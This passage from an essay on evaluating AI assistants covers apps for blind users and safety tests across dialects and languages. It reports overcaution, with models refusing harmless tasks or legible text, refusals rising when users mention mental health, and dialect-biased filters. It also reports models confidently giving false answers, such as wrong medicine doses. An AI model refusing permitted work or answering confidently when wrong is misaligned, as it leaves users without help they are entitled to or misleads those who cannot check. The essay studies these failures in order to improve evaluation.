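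Other scoring rules also imply thresholds for answering. Under decision utility, a model scores best by answering whenever its chance of being right exceeds the chance that the question is unanswerable. If these are 30% and 20%, it should guess, though it will be wrong 70% of the time. *VB* (Tripathi, 2026), a benchmark about what is visible in a photograph, gives a quarter of a point for declining, nothing for a wrong answer, and the model's stated confidence for a right one. To score highest, a model should always claim to be 100% sure and answer whenever its real chance of being right is above 25%. That threshold corresponds to a penalty of only a third of a point for a wrong answer, which is too low for reading medicine labels.

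The right penalty depends on whether the user can catch the error. Let $k$ be the chance of catching it, $b$ the harm if the user does and $h$ the harm if not. The average harm is

$$c = k\,b + (1-k)\,h$$

Suppose a correct answer earns one point, declining earns none, an error the user catches loses half a point, and an uncaught error loses 20. For a sighted user who glances at the label and catches 90% of errors, the average penalty per error is 2.45 points, so the model should answer if it is at least 71% sure. For a blind user who catches 20% of errors, the average penalty is 16.1 points and the threshold rises to 94%. In the survey by Karamolegkou and colleagues, people with visual impairments often mentioned difficulty checking whether an AI tool's information was correct. The penalty also varies with the task, because getting a shirt's colour wrong is usually less serious than misidentifying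 a pill, so a single threshold for a whole app will be too strict for some questions and too lax for others.

### When the model's confidence is wrong

The threshold rule works only if $p$ is accurate. Suppose a developer adjusts a model on ordinary photographs until answers with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time. With a penalty of 10, these answers earn an average of 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 points each. If answers with the same stated confidence are right only 75% of the time on blurred photographs, they average 0.75 − 2.5 = −1.75 points. The model would keep answering because its stated confidence would still be 95%.

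He and Chen give some evidence that such estimates can transfer poorly between datasets. One common method is to ask the model the same question ten times and measure how much the answers differ in meaning. It separated answerable from unanswerable questions with 69% accuracy on VAD-R, but only about 52% or 53% on TUBench and UNK-VQA. A classifier trained on data from VAD-R, using the model's scores for the first word of its answer, was 81% accurate on VAD-R but only 50% and 54% accurate on the other two.

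Models also differ in how well their stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Tripathi found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar accuracy, but one model's confidence was much better at this than the other's. A model's accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a confidence threshold will work, so an evaluator has to check the confidence scores on photographs from the people who will use the product.

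### How declining can widen the gap between groups

A confidence threshold that raises average accuracy may still do little for the users who need it most. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) let classifiers decline the cases in which they were least confident, using five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. Average accuracy rose on all five, but the group with the lowest accuracy often gained little. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, declining half of the cases raised this group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. When the task was to identify hair colour in celebrity photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell.

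The reason to test whether a model declines is that it can make confident errors. A chest X-ray model, for example, can learn to associate fluid around the lungs with the tubes that doctors insert to drain it. It may then be confidently wrong about patients who have the fluid but no tube, who are the ones most likely to need a diagnosis.

Jones and colleagues explain the effect by giving each answer a signed confidence, which is positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. With a threshold $\tau$, the model declines everything between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. Its accuracy on the rest is

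$$A(\tau) = \frac{P(M \ge \tau)}{P(M \ge \tau) + P(M \le -\tau)}$$

where $M$ is the signed confidence. Take three invented groups whose signed confidence follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a threshold of 1.

| Group's average signed confidence | Accuracy if the model answers everything | Share answered | Accuracy on those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 84.1% | 52% | 95.6% |
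| 0.25 | 59.9% | 33% | 68.2% |
| −0.25 | 40.1% | 33% | 31.8% |

The second group gains less than the first, so the gap between them grows from 24 to 27 points, and the second group also gets fewer answers. For the third group, declining makes the remaining answers worse. Jones and colleagues prove that, for bell curves and similar symmetric distributions, declining raises a group's accuracy if it was above 50% without any declining and lowers it if it was below. When they trained models to have similar accuracy across groups before any declining, declining helped every group, but this training requires group labels, which developers often lack.

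None of the five datasets concerns blind users, and in most of the low-scoring groups a misleading clue pointed to the wrong answer. Blind people's photographs could produce similar errors, as with the Sprite Zero that all four VLMs misidentified, but nobody seems to have measured whether models are especially confident when they make those errors.

Later work disagrees about whether the problem is inherent in declining. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021) attributes it to careless use, such as applying one rejection threshold to every group, and argues that a classifier designed with groups in mind can be both fair and accurate, though it will refuse more often. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that models tend to be less certain about under-represented groups, so a rule based on uncertainty withholds help from those groups most often. Both papers can be right,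 because the extra refusals that the first accepts may fall on these same groups. An app made for blind people can at least use their photographs to choose its threshold, which a general chatbot cannot easily do because it doesn't know who is asking.

The choice of confidence score also affects which pictures a model declines. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) compared the top label's lead over the runner-up with the top label's raw score in CLIP-type models, setting each threshold so that the model would answer about 80% of the pictures. On pictures of birds, with the lead as the score, the model answered 13 to 22 percentage points less often for the worst-served group than on average, because a waterbird photographed on land weakens the lead. The raw score cut this shortfall to between 4 and 6 points but raised the overall error rate by about 2 points.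 On a second dataset, of everyday objects in different settings, the raw score raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5 to 7 points and did not reliably reduce the shortfall.

Sahoo and colleagues also point out that adding random noise to the confidence score can make refusals more equal, but makes the score less useful for everyone. They therefore test whether a score does better than noise. On the second dataset, the raw score did not for one of the three models.

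If one group sends more photographs that can't support an answer, the model should decline that group's questions more often. It is therefore fairer to compare groups on two rates, the share of answerable questions the model declined and the share of unanswerable questions it answered.

### Over-refusal and advice on a better photograph

A model that declines too often is also a poor assistant. If it refuses to read a legible medicine label, the user has to photograph it again or find a person to help, and may stop using the app. Declining is therefore not always worth zero, as the threshold rule assumed. If its average value to the user is $v$, the model should answer only when

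$$p > \frac{c + v}{1 + c}$$

A bare refusal such as "I can't tell" wastes the user's time, so $v$ is slightly negative. Advice that leads to a readable photograph makes $v$ positive. With a penalty of 10, the threshold is 89% if $v$ is −0.2 and 95% if $v$ is 0.5. A model that gives good advice should decline more often, since the user is likely to get the answer on the next attempt.

Useful advice on retaking a photograph depends on identifying what is wrong with it. Tripathi requires models to give a reason code when they decline, and the codes correspond to different remedies. The user can move an obstruction, point the camera elsewhere if the object is out of the frame, add light if it is too dark, or move closer if it is too far away. One code covers facts that no photograph could show, for which the best advice is to stop taking pictures. The test also includes pairs of real photographs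 taken before and after a single physical change, such as moving an obstruction, and checks whether the model's judgement changes with the evidence. A version for blind users could pair two photographs of the same tin, one with the label half turned away and one with it facing the camera.

A refusal that gives the wrong reason can be worse than one that gives no reason. He and Chen tested a method that detects unanswerable questions and makes the model begin its reply with an apology and "because". The model was right about whether to answer or decline 81% of the time, but only 26% of its replies had the right content, meaning a correct answer or a correct explanation of what was missing. When asked for the number on a distant billboard that was too blurred to read, it replied that there was no billboard. A blind user might believe this and walk away, but could have moved closer if told that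 the billboard was too far away.

Models can also have trouble noticing that they need another view. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.0 Flash, on computer-generated rooms in which furniture hid an object or the camera angle made sizes misleading. As more of the object was hidden, the models became only slightly and inconsistently more likely to decline. Stronger models could often pick the most informative of five camera positions when asked to, but did much worse when they first had to recognise that the current view was unreliable. More careful prompts helped with unanswerable questions but lowered accuracy on answerable ones. Supplying a better view helped more than adding depth information to the misleading one.

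The images of those rooms have none of the blur or bad framing of handheld phone pictures, and choosing from five views is easier than telling a person how to move a camera. The VisAssist clips are closer to the real task, and an evaluator could compare a model's advice with the annotators' directions for moving the camera. In a stricter test, a volunteer would follow the advice and take a second photograph, and the evaluator would count how often that photograph contains the answer.

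## Following blind users through whole tasks

A test on fixed photographs stops at the model's answer. In real use, a person can take another photograph or ask again after an unhelpful answer, and may either notice a wrong answer or act on it. These later steps can change which model is better for the user.

Suppose that, for each photograph, the user gets the right answer with probability $s$, accepts a wrong answer with probability $w$, and otherwise learns that the photograph is no good and takes another. If these chances stay the same and the user never gives up, the task ends with the right answer with probability

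$$P = \frac{s}{s + w}$$

In a hypothetical comparison, Model A answers 60% of photographs correctly, gives a wrong answer that the user accepts for 10%, and requests another photograph for the remaining 30%. After retries, 86% of its tasks end correctly. Model B answers 65% correctly, gives an accepted wrong answer for 25%, and requests another photograph for 10%, so only 72% of its tasks end correctly. Model B scores higher on fixed photographs, but its users are about twice as likely to end up believing something false. Model A's users take more photographs, an average of 1.4 per task compared with 1.1.

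Real users give up, and their second photograph is often bad for the same reason as their first. An evaluator can only find out how often each happens by following people through their tasks.

### Retaking the photograph and asking again

*AI can describe a picture* (Mirchandani, October 2026) reports on a University of Maryland study that found Be My AI often gives blind users long answers instead of the specific information they need. *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) almost certainly describes the same study, since the university, the app and the finding all match. The researchers showed 11 blind people several ways to steer the app, such as asking for less detail. The participants then used it in daily life for ten days and submitted 363 interactions.

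In about 16% of the interactions, the user's first photographs did not contain the answer. Taking more photographs solved the problem in roughly two-thirds of these cases, but in 5.5% of all interactions the question could not be answered from any of the pictures. A test on fixed images can't distinguish these failures from the cases that more photographs solved. One participant photographed a bottle from many angles and distances, and even asked the app how to improve the picture, but never got a clear one. Another took three photographs of a razor's box without capturing the instructions.

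The typical interaction had three turns, and the longest had 21. Participants typed or dictated a median of 10 words per interaction and received 160 in reply. Hearing 160 words takes about a minute at ordinary speaking speed, though a screen reader can go faster. Some of this listening was unavoidable, because Be My AI did not accept a question with the first photograph. Users had to receive a general description before they could ask for a specific detail, such as an expiry date, and six of the 11 participants considered this a critical limitation.

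Participants judged between 79% and 85% of the interactions successful. (The range is due to 24 long exchanges with mixed outcomes.) But users can't report errors they don't notice. One participant rejected an expiry date of February 2024 on a bag of salad because she knew it couldn't be that old. A few others accepted wrong readings of microwave panels and washing-machine knobs, which are much harder to check, and presumably counted those tasks as successes.

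The participants also chose which interactions to submit. They were not in a hurry in about 85% of them and were in familiar surroundings in 88%, so the study gives little evidence about someone rushing through an unfamiliar station.

Live video could remove the wait between photographs, since a user can turn a packet while the camera is running. *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (Chang, Natalie and colleagues, 2025) found that it worked well for simple questions about things that stayed still, but poorly when people wanted spatial guidance in a changing scene.

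### How to run a diary study

In a diary study, participants record each use of a product as it happens, over days or weeks. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-week diary study of 20 blind and low-vision people, conducted between October and December 2024.

Commercial apps don't give researchers their usage data, so the team built its own, VisionPal, and modelled it on Microsoft's Seeing AI. The user took a photograph, heard a one-sentence description from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and could then ask questions about it. The study had four stages:

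- In a one-hour video call, each participant learned the app and submitted a practice entry.
- For two weeks, participants used the app as they liked, with a daily reminder and a suggested minimum of one entry a day.
- After each use, a six-question form asked how satisfied they were, how far they trusted the information, where they were, what they had wanted to know, what had gone wrong, and whether they had anything to add.
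- In a final interview of 60 to 90 minutes, participants looked back through their own entries, which helped them remember what they had been trying to do.

The app saved the photograph and conversation automatically, even when people left the form unfinished, as they did in 105 of the 551 entries. The researchers kept those entries in the analysis, which matters because people may be most likely to skip the form when a task has gone badly.

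The researchers then checked every description and answer against the photograph, without relying on the participant's opinion. This is the most laborious part of a diary study and also the most useful, because it can reveal errors that the participant never noticed. But when a photograph shows only half of a label, the researcher is missing the same evidence as the model. For important tasks, an evaluator could ask participants to keep the packet and check it during the interview.

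Two design choices probably affected what the team saw. The team deliberately used one-sentence descriptions, which leave out a lot, so that participants would ask questions. It also told participants not to base critical decisions on the app alone. An ethical study has to give this warning, but as a result fewer errors will have led to harm than in ordinary use.

### High ratings alongside wrong answers

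Participants rated their satisfaction with the app at 4.13 out of 5 on average and their trust in it at 3.76. Of the app's opening descriptions, 92% contained nothing false. Participants asked follow-up questions in 68% of entries, and the app did much worse on these. The table covers the 549 questions that the researchers considered answerable from the photograph.

| Result | Questions | Share |
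|---|---|---|
| Correct | 311 | 56.6% |
| Incomplete, but nothing false | 35 | 6.4% |
| Partly false | 43 | 7.8% |
| Entirely false | 79 | 14.4% |
| Declined | 59 | 10.7% |
| Ignored the question, or a technical failure | 22 | 4.0% |

About 22% of these questions therefore got an answer containing false information. The table leaves out another 77 questions whose answers weren't in the photograph. The share of false answers among all 626 questions would be 19% if the app declined all of those, and 32% if it made up an answer every time.

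Reading was the most common request and the one the app handled least reliably. Of 156 questions about text or graphics, the app declined 28 and gave false information in 54 of the 128 it answered. The errors were often small and easy to miss, such as a wrong cooking time or 100 mg in place of 200 mg. The app did much better on questions about visible features such as colour, with 77% correct.

The app refused at the wrong times. It usually declined to read text because the content seemed sensitive, but when text was illegible, it tended to answer anyway. It was also inconsistent about sensitive content. It read out one participant's letter, including details of his salary, but refused to do the same for another participant.

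Participants gave a low trust rating (1 or 2) to only 26 of the 446 entries with completed forms, or about 6%. This isn't directly comparable with the 22%, which is a share of questions. The low ratings mostly came from people who could check the answer immediately. A friend pointed out mould on a piece of cheese after the app had reported none, and a wrong seat number caused one participant trouble while boarding a plane. Users get no such immediate sign when the app gives a wrong dose. An evaluator can test whether unnoticed errors explain the scarcity of low ratings by comparing the trust ratings of entries with and without false answers.

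The ratings are still a large improvement. In an earlier diary study by some of the same researchers, with an older captioning model, satisfaction averaged 2.76 out of 5, and only 32% of 316 descriptions matched what a person would have said. The accuracy figures are harder to compare than the ratings because the newer study counted false details, which a one-sentence description has little room for, while the older one measured whether descriptions were as good as a human's.

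Participants had to have used Seeing AI or Be My AI before, so all 20 were experienced users. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues acknowledge that beginners are missing. Experienced users have probably learned how to hold the camera and which tasks tend to fail. Beginners may well have a harder time, though they might also trust the answers less.

The sample is also small, and participants contributed between 5 and 62 entries each. Assuming the same within-person correlation of 0.2 as earlier, the margin of error on the 22% would be about 9 points if everyone had asked the same number of questions. The model is two years old, so the figure describes GPT-4o, not the assistants people use now. The gap between how people rated the answers and how accurate they were is more likely to last, because it depends on what the user can check.

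### Errors that people remember

A survey reaches more people than a diary study, but it depends on their memory. Garg and colleagues surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States in March 2025, before testing models on product photographs. All the respondents regularly used AI to describe images, and more than 80% had a university degree.

About 63% of respondents needed two or three photographs to identify a product, 23% needed one and 10% needed more than four. Nearly half typically spent two to four minutes, and a fifth spent five to nine. Taking a good photograph was the hardest part for two-thirds of those who answered, and only six of the 86 felt very or extremely confident that they would know what was wrong with a rejected photograph. Seeing AI beeps to help users aim, but 27 people had mixed or negative experiences with the beeps and only 14 praised them. One respondent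 complained that developers tell users that a photograph is bad without explaining how to fix it, although many users have been blind since birth.

More than half of the survey respondents rarely or never had a sighted person verify the AI's product information. In a separate question about medicine labels, more than 45% said they would mostly read them with AI alone, so those people may be more careful than the rest.

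Some of the errors they recalled were absurd enough to be harmless, such as green beans identified as spark plugs. Others were plausible, such as garlic powder identified as turmeric, or frozen shrimp as chicken. One person became suspicious only because a prescription was taking far too long to finish, and called the pharmacy. Another used the wrong variety of lotion and didn't know it had left a white film on the skin until somebody mentioned it.

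People can only report the errors they notice. Garg and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which blind participants used an object recogniser on common foods and noticed only half of its mistakes, even after repeated attempts. If everyday use is similar, people miss about half of the errors. The share they notice also determines how heavily a test should penalise a wrong answer, so it is worth measuring directly.

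The largest sample comes from the American Foundation for the Blind, which surveyed 1,735 US adults in 2025, including 1,070 with a disability. Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, analysed the 622 who used AI to describe images or read text aloud, of whom 290 were blind or had low vision. Most users thought the descriptions were mostly or extremely accurate. But 21% of the blind and low-vision users said that an AI mistake had hurt them, compared with 9% of sighted users, with or without disabilities.

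One respondent asked for the directions on a tube of skin medicine and was told to chew four tablets twice a day. Another used AI to fill in tax forms and found serious errors only by checking with a person. Both caught the mistake in time, so the 21% seems to include near misses as well as damage.

Hanuschock and Silverman suggest that blind users suffer more from errors because they can't check the picture and because they use the tools for higher-stakes tasks. Frequency of use could also explain part of the difference, since about half of the blind and low-vision users relied on these descriptions every day, compared with 9% of sighted users, and so had many more chances to encounter a harmful mistake. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to ask people how often they had used the tool in, say, the past week and how many errors they had noticed.

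*The AI Quagmire* (2026), the American Foundation for the Blind's main report on the survey, describes the respondents as AI users, so people who never tried these tools, or tried them and gave up, probably had little influence on the results.

### When sighted judges rate the answers

Evaluators often hire sighted people to rate answers meant for blind users, because sighted raters are easier to recruit. In *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?*, Kim, An and colleagues (2025) had both groups judge descriptions of streets and other places for pedestrians.

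Six blind and low-vision people rated model answers on how afraid the description would leave them, whether they could act on it, whether it was sufficient and concise, and its overall quality. They preferred a short overview followed by details, with directions and distances in metres or steps, and disliked general warnings to watch out for cars. They also preferred answers that a person had edited, without knowing which those were. They disagreed about how much detail was best.

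The team then hired 25 sighted people to score a much larger set. It dropped the questions about fear and action because it concluded that sighted raters can't authentically judge a blind person's experience. The raters instead judged what they could see in the picture, such as whether the direction and distance were right and whether the answer missed a hazard. Confirming that a car is parked on the right doesn't establish whether the answer would help a blind pedestrian get past it.

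Kim and colleagues chose this split on principle and did not measure how much the two groups disagree. An evaluator could measure the disagreement by having both groups rate the same answers on the same scale. The test should include flawed pictures, because the team used only images that were clear to sighted people.

The foundation's survey is more direct evidence that the groups want different things. When asked how to improve the tools, blind and low-vision people wanted directions for moving the phone, while sighted people were more interested in features such as emotion and storytelling. A participant in the VisionPal study objected when the app described a setting as warm. She called this manipulative because she didn't want an app to tell her how to feel. If sighted raters reward warm, vivid descriptions, a developer who follows their scores could make the product worse for her.

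### What users gain

Error rates alone don't adequately explain why people keep using these tools. In the diary study, a Paralympic athlete used VisionPal to check that her guide dog was still nearby while she ran on a treadmill. A man moving house used it to find particular boxes, and a potter asked how his clay pieces would look to a sighted person. One participant wanted to know the layout of the buttons above his plane seat. The answer was inaccurate, but it helped him begin to make sense of the panel, and he thought this kind of access could be life-changing.

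Privacy is another benefit, though it depends on where the picture goes. In the foundation's survey, 60% of people who used visual descriptions would rather have an AI tool than a person read sensitive information to them, provided the tool didn't save or share the images. Only 17% of disabled users preferred the tool if it shared the images with a technology company. In the survey by Garg and colleagues, more than half of respondents would mostly choose AI to avoid embarrassment, and more than half would mostly choose a person when safety mattered most.

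A fair evaluation therefore compares the app with what the user would otherwise do, which may be to wait for a volunteer, ask a neighbour to read a bank letter, or go without the information. An evaluator can make this comparison by having participants do some tasks with the app and similar ones in their usual way.

### A scoring sheet for a whole task

To score a whole task, the evaluator needs to know the right answer in advance, so it is easiest to supply the items. Any medicines should be dummy packets. The participant works without help until they reach an answer or give up, then explains what they believe and what they would do next before the evaluator reveals the right answer. In an invented example, a participant wants a 200 mg dose and has a packet of 200 mg tablets.

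| Item | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | Whether the participant's final answer is right | No |
| Attempts | Photographs taken and questions asked | 3 photographs, 2 questions |
| Time | From picking up the item to the final answer or giving up | 3 min 40 s |
| Undetected errors | False information the participant still believes at the end | The app read the tablets as 100 mg |
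| Harm if acted on | None, minor or serious, given this person's situation and stated plan | Serious: they would take two tablets, double the dose they wanted |

Published results should separate people who gave up from those who finished with a wrong answer. Both failed the task, but the people who gave up know they still need to ask someone.

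## Safety tests for people who write or speak unusually

A chatbot can respond badly to people whose spelling, dialect or language differs from that of the messages its testers wrote. If the message is about chest pain or suicidal thoughts, a bad reply can do far more harm than a photo app misreading the label on a blind user's tin of food. Researchers have mostly looked for such failures by rewording messages and comparing the replies, and their results are more mixed than those for photographs.

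### Three failures to score separately

| Failure | Messages that test for it | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful help | Requests the model should refuse | It gives the help |
| Missed danger | Messages that describe a danger, such as stroke symptoms | The reply does not act on the danger |
| Needless refusal | Harmless requests | It refuses or withholds the answer |

An evaluator needs a separate rate for each type of failure in each group. A combined score could make a model look safe for a group because it refused everything the group sent. Missed dangers may also be rare, so by the rule of three, a small test that finds none is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

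A model can also avoid giving harmful help because it didn't understand the request, so a safety test could rate it safest in the languages it understands least. *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for African languages, accounts for this by giving low safety scores to incoherent or off-topic replies to harmful requests, even if they contain nothing harmful. It also gives low safety scores to unjustified refusals of harmless requests.

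The usual experiment gives a model the same message in two wordings. If $b$ is the number of messages it handles correctly only in the original wording, $c$ the number it handles correctly only in the new one, and $n$ the total, the difference in accuracy and its approximate margin of error are

$$d = \frac{b - c}{n}, \qquad \text{margin} \approx \frac{1.96\sqrt{b + c}}{n}$$

*Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) tested the knowledge of four models with the same 433 engineering questions in Persian and in English. Each model got between 14% and 20% of the questions right in only one language, but these differences nearly cancelled out. The largest gap in overall accuracy was 2.5 points in favour of English, and none of the gaps was statistically significant. If 17% of the answers differ in this way, the margin of error for the gap is about 3.9 points.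 It would be about 5.8 points at 75% accuracy if the two languages had unrelated sets of 433 questions.

Most of the changes were probably not due to the language, because the answers to only five questions changed in the same direction for at least three of the four models. An evaluator should therefore also ask each question twice in the same wording, to measure how often the answer changes anyway.

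### Medical advice when only the wording changes

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, took this precaution. They started with just over 200 medical cases, some from AI-written summaries of cancer patients and others from a Reddit forum. They made nine kinds of change that did not alter the symptoms, such as adding typing errors, extra spaces, hesitant phrases ("sort of", "maybe") and colourful ones ("wow", "really"). Four models, including GPT-4, then gave advice on each version. The table shows the effect on advice about whether the patient could manage at home, in percentage points above the rate for repeated answers to the original message.

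| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed towards less care | Wrongly changed towards less care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Hesitant language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

The last column shows one form of missed danger, in which the models told people who needed care to stay at home. Colourful language increased these errors the most. Typing errors made the advice less stable but added few errors of this kind. Overall accuracy did not change, so about as many other answers must have changed from wrong to right. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have missed the added danger.

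In a separate test of diagnosis, accuracy fell by 5 to 9 points with every type of change. Adding extra spaces lowered accuracy about as much as swapping the patient's gender. Because the drops were so similar, something common to all the altered versions may have been partly responsible. The team warns against expecting any particular change to push a model in a particular direction.

However, a follow-up study, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found that five models recommended unnecessary care more often than ten doctors did, and that rewording often made this worse. Both results can be true, because the earlier study's main error measure counted only changes towards less care, and a model whose advice has become unstable will make more errors in both directions.

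The follow-up also shows that the most accurate model is not always the steadiest. GPT-4o matched the doctors' majority advice on 91.7% of the original decisions, slightly more often than individual doctors did, but its accuracy fell by 10.1 points when the patient's tone was colourful. MedGemma started with the lowest accuracy but never lost more than 3.6 points.

Rewording a message can accidentally change what the right advice is, so the team repeated the analysis on cases where the doctors' majority gave the same advice for both versions. Averaged over four kinds of change, accuracy still fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o and 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B, which is good evidence that the models are unstable. The doctors' accuracy barely changed, but this was almost inevitable because the cases were chosen for the consistency of their advice, so the result is weak evidence that doctors are steadier.

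The way a case is written can also affect people's judgment. In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), medical students recommended less care when a model had turned cases into summaries or conversations than they did for the original cases. The models' advice did not shift in this way.

All of these models are now old. *MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 60 low-risk health questions, each worded in many ways. The models answered every question, and two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 replies. Colloquial wording did not significantly change how much essential information the replies left out. Replies to Chinese questions left out less than replies to English ones. The only consistent disadvantage was for questions in less technical and less structured language,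 whose replies scored 0.12 points worse on a five-point scale of missing information. This effect is small, but the missing information sometimes included when to see a doctor.

### What happens when members of the public ask

In rewording experiments, researchers assume that the user's message contains all the facts. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested LLMs with messages that people wrote themselves. They gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom written medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden and severe headache. Participants had to name possible conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. One group used GPT-4o, one used Llama 3 and one used Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches or their own knowledge.

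The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average when the researchers gave them the full scenario, but in only 66% to 73% when they talked with participants. Participants then included a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. The models alone chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using them chose it less than 44.2% of the time, which was no better than the control group.

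The sample matched the adult population, so writing differently from a test isn't limited to small groups of people. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out information the model needed, and the user supplied more later in only seven of those. The models also gave inconsistent advice to two people who described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

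The participants were acting out a scenario, and someone with a real headache might describe it better. Even so, tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. Scores on medical exam questions about the same topics were largely unrelated to how well participants did, and results from conversations with simulated users were only weakly related.

### Users who say who they are

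A model may also treat people differently because of what they say about themselves. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, added a short user biography before multiple-choice questions. Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11% of the questions when the biography described a foreign user with little education, compared with 3.6% without a biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B did not refuse more often, but all three models were less accurate for less educated users on a test about common misconceptions. For highly educated users, country of origin made essentially no difference to GPT-4 or Llama 3. The team acknowledges that the biographies were caricatures and that people rarely introduce themselves like this.

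Chatbots now store facts about their users, which makes the question more practical. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested newer models with one line in memory stating that the user spoke English as a second language, had left school at 15, had a low income or had dyslexia. The researchers predicted that such a line would raise the share of replies with missing information by at least ten percentage points for Gemini and DeepSeek, but the largest increase was eight points, for second-language speakers using Gemini, and most of the others were indistinguishable from zero. A stored preference for brevity raised Gemini's share from 16% to 64%. The study doesn't exactly replicate the earlier one, which measured accuracy and refusals, but it suggests that a user's background affects these models' replies less than a stored instruction does.

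Mentioning a mental health condition can have a larger effect. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) measured how often models refused harmless tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of them with no information about the user, 38.1% with a general biography and 46.0% when the biography also mentioned a mental health condition. More than half of the increase came from having any biography at all, and a study that didn't test the general biography would have attributed all of it to the mental health condition. Refusals of harmful tasks also tended to rise, so the model became safer by one of the three measures and worse by another. Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the harmless tasks when it had no biography.

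For people who want support, a refusal can feel like an accusation. One participant in *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) told a chatbot that alcohol had begun to tire them as they aged, and the chatbot treated this as a request for medical advice. The participant suggested that the chatbot could gently ask what the person meant.

### Dialect

In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested filters that screen requests to image generators. They used 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts, each in standard American English and five other varieties of English. One open-source filter, NSFW-T, wrongly flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in standard English, 32.4% in African American Vernacular English and 43.8% in Chicano English. The rate for Indian English was almost the same as for standard English, and the rate for Jamaican English was lower, at about 8%. OpenAI's moderation service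 flagged fewer of the harmful prompts in Jamaican English (25.4%) than in standard English (30.0%).

The same change of dialect can therefore cause needless refusals with one filter and harmful help with another. The team also describes a third filter, LatentGuard, as flagging too much because it caught more of the harmful prompts when they were in dialect. A filter is supposed to catch harmful prompts, so this isn't a failure by itself, but LatentGuard's rate of wrongly flagging harmless prompts was also 4.3 points higher in African American Vernacular English.

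To test whether the filters reacted badly to any unfamiliar text, the team added random typing errors to the standard prompts until the numerical representation of each had moved as far from the original as the dialect version had. Typing errors did not reproduce the pattern, and their effect differed from that of dialect by up to 28.3 points. Retraining NSFW-T on equal amounts of each variety removed the bias. However, a language model wrote all the dialect prompts, so real speakers' prompts might give different figures.

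Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two small open models to complete sentences from Wikipedia about subjects such as race and religion. The models refused more often when the user claimed to be Black, but almost never when the request was in African American Vernacular English or Singaporean English. The replies to dialect requests were also more negative about sensitive subjects. But the study used only one sentence of instructions for each dialect, so the result might depend on that sentence. An evaluator should use many sentences, written by people who speak the dialect.

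### Other languages

Official bodies have begun to test safety across languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes an exercise led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom. It tested two open models in ten languages and required 6,000 newly translated prompts. Translating the same prompts makes results comparable across languages, but the test contains only what the original writers thought to ask. It is a poor measure of safety for people who mix two languages in a sentence or ask about local medicines and customs.

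Models' knowledge varies by culture as well as by language. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday life in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopian culture. Safety training can also be weaker in languages that developers rarely test, and people can exploit this.

Needless refusals, however, seem to have become rare in at least one setting. *HealMed* (2026) asked four models open-ended medical questions in nine languages, with 400 replies per language. GPT-4o refused 2% of the questions in Zulu and 1.5% in Swahili. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% across all nine languages, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. These results suggest that a finding about refusals can go out of date within two years, though they don't mean the answers were equally good.

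### Whether the message has lost information

A blurred photograph may no longer show the brand on a tin, so the system should decline to answer or ask for another picture. A misspelt message may still contain all the information the system needs. "My cheast hurts and my arm is num" describes the same symptoms as the correctly spelt version, so the reply should be just as good. Asking this person to rephrase would delay help they may need urgently.

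An evaluator can check whether an unusual prompt preserves the original message by asking someone to reconstruct it. Kim and colleagues had a model translate every dialect prompt back into standard English, and the translations differed negligibly from the originals in meaning and toxicity. The information was still there, so the filters had no good reason to treat the dialect prompts differently. Speakers of the dialect would be a better check, since a model may miss or invent shades of meaning.

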